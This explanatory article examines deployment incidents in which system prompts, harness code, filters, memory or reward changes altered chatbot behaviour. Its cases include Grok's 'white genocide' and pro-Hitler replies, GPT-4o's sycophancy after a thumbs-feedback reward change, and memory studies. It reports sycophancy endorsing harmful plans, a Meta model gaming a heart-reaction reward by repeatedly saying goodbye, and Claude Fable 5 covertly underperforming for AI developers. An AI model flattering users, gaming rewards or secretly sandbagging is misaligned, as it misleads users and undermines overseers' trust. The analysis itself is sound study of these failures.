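# Deployment incidents in which runtime changes overrode a model's trained alignment

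## The parts of a deployed chatbot and the incidents in outline

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a large language model and the software that makes it a product. The model is an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while it answers. Much of the rest can change overnight without any training, including the instructions the company places before every conversation, the notes it keeps on each user, the web pages the chatbot fetches, and the filters on its output. The behavior users see depends on both the training and these other parts.

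Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 showed that the parts of a chatbot around the model also affect its behavior. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a question about a baseball player's salary by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes many such replies. In July Grok praised Hitler. According to xAI, both failures came from instructions added at runtime, which left the trained model unchanged. The other famous case that year, GPT-4o's flattery of ChatGPT users in April, began instead with further training of the model by OpenAI.

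### What training puts into the weights

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model gains knowledge and fluency by learning to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual post-training procedure. The model first learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the trainers' software rates them and updates the weights to make high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. Each rating is a reward signal. OpenAI combines many such signals, which measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour.

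"Trained alignment" here means the tendencies to be honest, safe and helpful that post-training put into the weights. The weights make some answers more probable than others, given the preceding text, rather than storing a list of rules to look up.

*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), an essay on how censors could misuse alignment methods, adds a third layer of control, at the time of use. It describes filtering the pre-training data as requiring very large computing resources and having "fundamental" effects. Post-training takes fewer resources, and its effects are "persistent". Runtime control is easy, takes few resources and is "superficial". It is superficial in that deleting a line of instructions undoes it, but the line can still change behaviour a great deal while it is in place. The essay counts Grok's praise of Hitler among the side effects of prompt changes.

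### One message, step by step

Suppose a nurse who has used a chatbot for months asks it whether to quit her job. Call her message x. Before the model runs, the harness (the software around the model) gathers other text to go with x.

The first part is the system prompt, s, which contains standing instructions from the operator. The operator is whoever deploys the model in a product, often the company that trained it. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological bias in chatbots, reprints the system prompt xAI used for Grok 4. Most of it covers practical matters, such as which apps carry which model and where to send people who ask about prices. A few lines govern conduct. For example, when a controversial question needs a search, Grok is to look for sources that represent all sides. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*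 that programmers who reach a model through its API, the interface for other software, may get no system prompt.

The harness may then add a memory profile, m, which is a stored summary of facts about the user and here might mention her profession and her two children. It may also run a search and add the retrieved text, r. It also adds the conversation so far, h, which includes the model's earlier answers and, in some products, its earlier reasoning. The context is all of this text together with x.

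Next, the harness selects the model and its settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends an "effort" value with each request that controls how long the model thinks. Other products choose the model by topic. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards that send certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

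Only now does the model run. It draws an answer y from a probability distribution:

y ~ p_θ(y | s, m, r, h, x)

Here θ stands for the weights, and the bar means "given". The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each draw depends on everything before it. With c for the whole context, an answer of n tokens has the probability

p_θ(y | c) = p_θ(y₁ | c) × p_θ(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p_θ(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

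A line in s that directly changes only the opening words of a reply can still affect the rest, because the later words depend on the opening.

Filters may check the request before this step, the answer after it, or both. Ball and Hackemann report that *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large finish an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced with a refusal. An output filter probably caused this, though nobody outside the company could confirm it.

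Training changes the model's weights, θ. A runtime change alters one of the other terms in the formula, or the software that assembles them and filters the answer. Routing is harder to classify because it uses a different model's θ for one reply. It still counts as a runtime change here because the harness makes the switch and no model's weights change.

### Who can change each part

Only the developer can change θ in a closed model, and doing so is slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year, each with new post-training. A candidate update goes through automated tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations that can block a launch, and a trial on a small number of users. Reverting an update is much quicker because the old weights already exist. The rollback of April 2025 took about a day.

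The system prompt is ordinary text that an operator can rewrite in minutes, and how much review an edit gets varies widely. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an xAI employee added a line to Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking anyone. In May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone got around it, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). By contrast, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company tested a new line for Claude Code's prompt over several weeks in 2026 and saw no harm. Engineers found the harm only after release, in an ablation that used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each.

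Nobody approves the contents of m, r and h in this way. A memory profile is built from one user's conversations, so a test on a fresh account will miss its effects. Retrieved text can come from anyone able to publish a page or a post, including people who plant instructions for a model to find. On X, the social network where Grok answers in public, strangers may have written the thread above a question. A company can, however, review the code that selects and arranges this text.

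Harness code goes through normal software engineering, which is better at catching crashes than changes in how the model behaves. A bug in Claude Code that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it. Harness code can also change the prompt without anyone editing the prompt. According to xAI, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a July 2025 update to another part of its software brought a set of discarded instructions back into use.

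Filters and routing rules can also change quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a Fable 5 user was switched to the weaker model for asking "What is protein?", and that the same question soon got a normal reply. Fable 5 also had a hidden limit. Its system card, the technical document published with a model, said that it would give less effective help to people developing frontier language models, without telling them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes the outcry and Anthropic's apology.

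### The same weights in two products

Two products can share the same weights θ and still behave differently, because every answer also depends on the context. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and describes it as the "same underlying model" as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Mythos 5 may therefore fully answer a question about a software vulnerability that Fable 5 would hand over to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most users would notice no difference.

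In another example, Claude Code users complained of worse answers for weeks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic said that programmers who called the same models directly through the API were unaffected.

Such comparisons are harder to interpret from outside. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In February 2026 a model named Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API. On the website, a model with the same name gave 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs and 40 and 42 in the other two. The result doesn't establish why the two products differed. A system prompt or a filter could produce that gap. So could a difference in settings, because the API tests fixed the randomness of the output at its minimum and the website used whatever setting xAI had chosen. xAI may also have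 served different weights under the same name.

### The incidents

The table uses the notation above, and "first remedy" means the first step the company took.

| Date | Product | Part changed | Symptom | Duration | First remedy | Who established the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok | s | Disregard of sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | Brief | Removal of the line | Users, who saw the line in the public prompt; xAI confirmed it to them, Nolan reports |
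| 24–25 April 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | **θ (change of weights)** | Flattery; support for users' doubts, anger and impulses | About 5 days | Edit to s, then rollback | OpenAI, as an "early assessment" |
| 14 May 2025 | Grok on X | s | "White genocide" in unrelated replies | A few hours, according to Platformer | Reversal of the edit | xAI |
| 7–8 July 2025 | Grok on X | s, by way of harness code | Antisemitic replies, praise of Hitler | 16 hours | Suspension of replies | xAI, by ablation |
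| Early November 2025 | Grok on the web | Unknown | Steady scores near 71 for the ethnonationalist claim, after erratic ones | At least 2 weeks | None known | Nobody; Scarso and colleagues recorded the shift |
| From November 2025 | ChatGPT and Codex (GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5) | θ (change of weights) | Goblins and gremlins in metaphors | About 5 months or more | Withdrawal of the "Nerdy" personality | OpenAI |
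| 4 March 2026 | Claude Code | Harness: default effort | Answers that users found less intelligent | 34 days | Clearer display of the setting | Anthropic |
| 26 March 2026 | Claude Code | Harness: deletion of reasoning from h | Forgetfulness, repetition | 15 days | Bug fix | Anthropic |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Code | s | Weaker coding; a 3% drop on one evaluation | 4 days | Removal of the line | Anthropic, by ablation |
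| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Filters | Weaker help for AI developers, without notice | About a day, until Anthropic announced a change | Visible hand-over to Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, in its own system card |

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style. The company later added a line to the instructions of Codex, its programming assistant, to curb the habit.

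The last column deserves some suspicion because, in most rows, only the company that caused the problem could find the cause, and readers have to rely on its account. Outsiders usually identified only the symptoms. During the May 2025 episode, the computer scientist Jen Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that Grok's answers were too alike to be chance and that someone must have "hard-coded" them. This was close to xAI's later explanation. For Claude Code, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and found that the assistant was editing sooner and researching less. InfoQ (2026) judged that these symptoms closely matched Anthropic's report, though the report did not support every claim. Missing records can also prevent outsiders from checking a company's account. xAI blamed the July 2025 incident on three lines of instructions. The programmer Willison (2025)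 reproduced them on his blog and found that one did not appear anywhere in xAI's published prompt history.

GPT-4o is in the table even though its weights changed. To users it looked like the Grok cases, because a familiar product behaved differently from one day to the next and OpenAI had not announced the update. Ezell and colleagues place it in the same class as Grok's failure of May 2025, because they group training and system prompts together as "system factors" that stay the same from one use to the next. The two need to be separated to identify what controls behaviour, and GPT-4o is a useful contrast because its weights changed and the lasting repair was to restore the old ones. The incident also involved runtime components. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the harm while the new weights were still in use. It also said that stored memories made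 the flattery worse "in some cases", though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

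## The reward change that made GPT-4o flatter its users

On Friday 25 April 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a GPT-4o update that had "improved both intelligence and personality". Within hours users were complaining of sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of truth or of the user's own interests. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, recounts the exchange. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, users reported worse replies, in which ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick", approved of a decision to stop taking medication and, allegedly, supported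 plans to commit terrorism. People shared these replies because they were shocking, so they show how extreme ChatGPT's sycophancy could be but are weak evidence of how often such replies occurred.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and on Sunday night it edited the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. Late on Tuesday, as VentureBeat (2025) reported, the company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May explains how that feedback came to influence the model.

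### What the update changed in training

OpenAI assembles an update from many small adjustments to post-training. Engineers test the adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. In April the candidate adjustments included better use of user feedback, changes related to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

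One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The post doesn't include the signals' weights or a description of the primary signal.

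OpenAI's two accounts differ somewhat on how new the use of thumbs feedback was. The April statement presents it as a normal part of teaching models to apply OpenAI's principles, while the May post calls it an additional signal introduced in this update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had collected this data for a couple of years, apparently without using it this way. Users' preferences had probably already influenced training in other ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams analyzed how the April model had been trained and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

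### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a user asks whether to put her savings into the cereal cafe. A candid reply explains why the plan will probably lose money, while a flattering reply calls it bold and original. Using made-up numbers, say the primary signal scores the candid reply 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60, and the user-feedback signal scores them 0.55 and 0.85.

If user feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the combined rewards are:

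R(candid) = 0.80(1 − w) + 0.55w = 0.80 − 0.25w

R(flattering) = 0.60(1 − w) + 0.85w = 0.60 + 0.25w

The two replies tie at w = 0.4. Below that the candid reply earns more, and above it the flattering one does.

How strongly the model responds to a difference in reward depends on a second quantity. Trainers usually don't let a model chase reward without limit, because it would drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the known solution to this problem. The ideal trained model gives a reply y to a prompt x with probability

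p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is the same for every reply to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reply's probability is divided by another's. What remains is a rule for the odds of flattery against candour:

new odds = old odds × exp((R(flattering) − R(candid))/β)

Take β = 0.05, and a starting model equally likely to give either reply.

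| Weight w on user feedback | R(candid) | R(flattering) | Odds multiplied by | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.018 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.738 | 0.663 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.725 | 2.7 | 73% |

Raising w from 0.25 to 0.5 turns a mostly candid model into a mostly flattering one, though neither reply's combined reward changes by more than about 0.06. The table also suggests how changes that looked harmless separately could do damage together. If two adjustments each added 0.25 to the effective weight on user approval, the model would still give the candid reply four times out of five in tests of either one alone, but with both it would mostly flatter.

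The result depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5, which keeps the trained model close to its starting point, raising w from 0 to 0.5 increases the flattering share only from 40% to 52%. Real training at best approximates the ideal solution, and OpenAI combines more than two signals. The example shows that a modest reweighting can reverse a behaviour, but not how large OpenAI's reweighting was.

### Whether users really reward flattery

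The example assumes that users score flattery above candour. The closest public test of such a signal is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It used the heart reactions that people can give to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, to predict the chance of a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in whether this signal had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

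In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, while the average helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. At 0.3, the model also exploited the signal by saying goodbye, since people often leave a heart as they end a chat. In some cases it said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The experiment didn't measure sycophancy, though the heart-predicting model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. A live test scored on hearts would have picked the least helpful of the three versions.

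Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation of this kind makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let q be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. In the notation used above, training changes that share by

q(1 − q)(M₁ − M₀)/Z

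where M₁ is the average of exp(R/β) over the endorsing answers and M₀ the average over the correcting ones. If q is close to zero the change is too, so optimisation amplifies a tendency that the model already has. And because the averages are of exponentials, a few endorsing answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with mediocre ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on those questions and fell on the rest. They also conjecture that the bias is worst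 when people rate answers to their own prompts, because people favour answers that match their beliefs. Thumbs data are collected this way, but the conjecture is untested.

Researchers at Meta have since found a weaker effect in human ratings. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three human preference datasets by how much they validated the user. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response.

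This is evidence against the general idea that human feedback teaches flattery because people like to hear that they are right. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's explanation, because the results varied greatly with who did the rating. On false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries and took part in a study of diverse values. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are more like the Arena voters.

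A model can also learn to flatter without user votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then trained a small model on the judge's scores. Criteria that stressed a value produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played it down. OpenAI similarly acknowledged in its first statement that attempts to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. Because the April update included several changes and no ablation has been published, it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed to the flattery.

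### The decision to launch

Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and narrowed them to a handful that did best on intelligence and safety evaluations. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

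OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, also "generally looked good", but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The evaluations that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so a model that praised a sincere user's bad idea would pass them.

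The A/B tests were poorly suited to filling the gap. OpenAI judges them by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings in the tests could show that the training had worked without showing that the answers had improved.

The remaining check was hands-on testing by experienced staff, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says that some testers found the model slightly off, that some were more concerned about its tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged". But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking, and three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion took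 place outside the formal test. Even so, a team that sets up a channel to discuss a problem has noticed more than a vague oddness, and OpenAI's wording makes the warning sound weaker than the employees' account does.

OpenAI launched the model because users who had tried it liked it, and a week later it described the decision as "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, by April 2025. A spokesperson responded that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

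Legal proceedings may produce better evidence on the decision. The Decoder reported in February 2026 that a California judge had ordered 13 lawsuits consolidated over users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. Until such records become public, accounts of the launch depend on the company's own posts and employees' recollections, some of them anonymous.

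### What OpenAI changed afterwards

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was among "the last couple of" updates that Altman wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Experts told Fortune (2025) at the time that there was no easy fix, and that a full one would require substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

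In its May post, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's unease could have stopped HH. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, consider an early trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

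The clearest result came in August 2025 with GPT-5. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In the worked example, this would mean subtracting a penalty from the flattering reply's reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more agreeable. For the two replies above, at w = 0.5, that penalty is 0.05, which equals the flattering reply's lead and returns the odds to where they started. They warn that any detector of agreement makes mistakes, and that a model trained against it may learn to exploit them.

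On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. Early measurements on live traffic showed 69% less sycophancy in responses to free users and 75% less in responses to paying users. The live figures are more persuasive, because a model trained on a sycophancy score should do well on a similar test. None of these figures covers HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier.

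OpenAI also filled a gap it had admitted in its May post, where it said its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process. On 27 October 2025, a few weeks after updating ChatGPT's default model, it published new evaluations for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80%.

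Outsiders can't easily learn whether a sycophancy test has ever held back a release. OpenAI publishes system cards for models it ships, so a candidate that failed would normally have no card. The cards also don't always show the test in the same place. The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has headings for disallowed content, vision, accidental destruction of data and confirmations during computer use, but none for sycophancy, though the company may well run the test without giving it a heading.

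OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying subscribers after GPT-5 arrived because users protested when it first tried to remove the model. It retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. According to the Journal, company officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. The lawsuits have continued. The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm* describes one from July 2026 over conversations with GPT-4o the year before.

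### Training failure or runtime failure

The April update changed GPT-4o's alignment through training rather than overriding it at runtime. The mix of rewards favoured different behaviour from what OpenAI's Model Spec described, and training shifted the weights towards the rewarded behaviour. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy both before and after the update, but it is a guide for the people who train and test the models, and leaving its text unchanged doesn't prevent the weights from changing.

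OpenAI's decision to restore the old weights, rather than rely on its prompt edit, supports this reading. So does the GPT-5 card, which says system prompts have "a more limited impact" on a model's output than changes in post-training.

The system prompt also seems to have contributed. Georgetown Law cites a remark by Aidan McLaughlin, who worked at OpenAI, that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, the prompt caused some of the flattery of the first three days, and the Sunday edit partly undid a mistake made at launch. To measure how much the weights and the prompt each contributed, someone would have to run the March and April weights with both system prompts and compare the four combinations. OpenAI's posts don't include this comparison, and outsiders can't make it without the withdrawn weights. A full comparison would also need accounts with and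 without stored memories.

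## What stored memories of the user add

Until April 2025, ChatGPT's memory relied on "saved memories", short notes such as a user's name or goals. On 10 April, two weeks before the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could also draw on all of a user's past chats. People who complained of flattery later that month could therefore have been seeing the effects of new weights, the new memory feature, or both.

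Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reported that the new feature was going to paying subscribers outside the UK and the European Economic Area. Willison noted from OpenAI's help pages that free users had only saved memories at the time. They began to get a lightweight version of the new feature on 3 June, according to an update to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024).

### From a chat to a later prompt

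A memory system starts with extraction, in which a language model reads a conversation and writes short statements about the user. ChatGPT can do this after each message and Claude at the end of a session, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The system then stores the statements. Mem0, a commercial product that developers can add to a chatbot, keeps them as plain sentences, while Zep, another such product, links them in a graph. When the user starts a new chat, the system selects some or all of the statements and the harness inserts them into the context, often in the system prompt.

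*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) gives an example of how a stored memory can go wrong. A simulated user says that adenine, one of the building blocks of DNA, pairs with uracil in both RNA and DNA. The assistant replies that in DNA it pairs with thymine, and the user half-accepts this. The memory system might then store only "User believes that adenine pairs with uracil in nucleic acids". If the user asks a month later which base adenine pairs with in DNA, the question is neutral, but the context now has a line that favors uracil and no record of the correction.

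In the notation used earlier, the effect of a memory profile m on the chance of a wrong answer y is

Δ = p_θ(y | m, x) − p_θ(y | x)

with the rest of the context held fixed. The weights θ are the same in both terms, so Δ measures a runtime effect. Its size still depends on θ, because training shapes how strongly a model responds to notes about the user.

OpenAI's May 2025 post discusses memory both as part of training and as a runtime input. The April update included training changes to "better incorporate" memory. The rollback removed these changes, which had altered the model's weights (θ). OpenAI also reported that, at runtime, stored memories worsened sycophancy "in some cases", but it had no evidence of a broad effect. It didn't describe these cases or say how it had looked for a broader effect.

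### An experiment with real users

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the closest public test with real people's chats. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used the study's chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, instead of their usual one. Each student sent an average of 90 queries in one continuous conversation, which averaged about 34,000 tokens.

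The researchers then took ten posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. Its users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. The researchers had ChatGPT shorten the posts and end each with a question such as "Was I wrong?" In one, a traveler with a European visa goes to a free hotel during a 17-hour layover and leaves a friend, who has no visa, at the airport.

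Five models answered these questions with no context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile of up to 20 sentences drawn from it. GPT-4o judged the answers. An answer counted as "agreement sycophancy" if it gave no hint that the person asking had done something wrong.

| Model | Rate with no context | Change with the student's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
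| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The changes are in percentage points, so a profile raised Gemini's rate from 30% to roughly 75%. Llama may have avoided a similar increase because it was bad at writing profiles. It also handled long inputs poorly. The researchers had to exclude 38% of the student conversations for Llama because it responded to them with gibberish.

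GPT-4o's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300 answers, which is respectable given that pairs of annotators agreed only 75.2% of the time. I worry more about the standard of correctness, which comes from Reddit users' votes on long posts. The short versions leave out much of what those users knew. One asks whether it was wrong to want to leave a Super Bowl party when the game was already decided, and many people would say no. This makes the baseline rates hard to interpret, but it matters less for the changes between conditions, because every condition used the same questions.

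The prompt also told the model to extract the user's key personality traits from the profile and use them to formulate its response, so the figures combine the effects of the profile and the instruction to personalize. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. In the two models they checked, how accurately the model had understood a student's personality made no significant difference to agreement.

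How accurately a model inferred the user's views did matter for another kind of sycophancy. The students rated how closely explanations of US policy matched their own politics. Having the conversation in context made no significant difference to these ratings on average. But when Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini had inferred a student's views very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it had inferred nothing.

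The study could not test the memory features of ChatGPT or any other commercial chatbot, because companies don't offer them through the API.

### How large the effect is

Other tests from 2026 give very different figures, mostly because the researchers chose questions and counted failures differently. Pulipaka and colleagues report a median failure rate of 97.8% across 18 models. They used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models defer to the user's stored beliefs, and kept 200 that people judged realistic. A model failed a combination if any of three answers was sycophantic.

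By this measure, GPT-4o failed 88% of the time, and 69.5% with only one attempt. GPT-5.2, the best of the 18 models, failed 59% and 36% of the time. When the researchers removed the memories, the five models they retested still failed about 30% of the time on average. So memory can make GPT-4o much more sycophantic. The researchers were searching for failures, so these figures are a poor guide to how often this happens to ordinary users.

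Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular fictional user, and counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or resistance. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the failure rate in all 14 models tested. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

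This doesn't show that memory matters more than training, because the 3-point training effect in the previous section was measured on one small model, using grading criteria chosen to bring out a difference.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested memory systems with 1,700 questions based on the long conversations of 20 people. Adding memory lowered models' overall scores by 26% to 61%, but less than a quarter of the questions concern sycophancy, and over half test whether a chatbot keeps repeating itself. Scores on the sycophancy questions alone also fell sharply. On questions that contained a factual error related to the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting the error without memory and between 38 and 44 with it.

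### Length, profile or extraction

Stored memories make the context longer, but evidence conflicts on whether a longer context by itself makes a model more agreeable. When Jain and colleagues added unrelated, machine-written conversations, sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding questions, it fell by 1.45 points. The studies used different models and different filler text, and either could explain the disagreement. Length can't be the main reason profiles affect sycophancy, because Gemini's rate rose far more with a 20-sentence profile than with the whole conversation it was based on.

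The effect of memories depends heavily on their content, and also on how far they are from the user's message. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, a profile of the wrong person made little difference. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped memories among 50 of their combinations, failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. With 32,000 tokens of technical questions between the profile and the user's message, the profile added 3.9 points rather than 7.

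Bensal and colleagues provide the best evidence on extraction. They simulated chats in which a user holds a mistaken view and the assistant politely corrects it. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full chat or the notes that a commercial memory product had extracted from it. They counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer for one that fitted the user's mistake.

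GPT-5.2 gave sycophantic answers to moral questions 5.7% of the time when it had the full chat. That rose to 18.1% with notes from Zep, 34.3% with notes from MemOS and 41.2% with notes from Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full chat to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. The effect was much weaker on science questions, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. The researchers found no meaningful sycophancy in mathematics.

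Some of the moral switches may be defensible. In one item a bully demands everyone's lunch money, and the "correct" choice is to stand up to him rather than run away. If a user has said that safety comes first, advice to leave isn't obviously a failure. The researchers based the scenarios on norms that crowd workers broadly accepted, but that agreement doesn't settle every case.

To find out which step was responsible, they varied the text the model received and the prompt around it. These are the rates of sycophancy on the moral questions:

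| Text given to the model | Minimal prompt | Prompt presenting the text as memories |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

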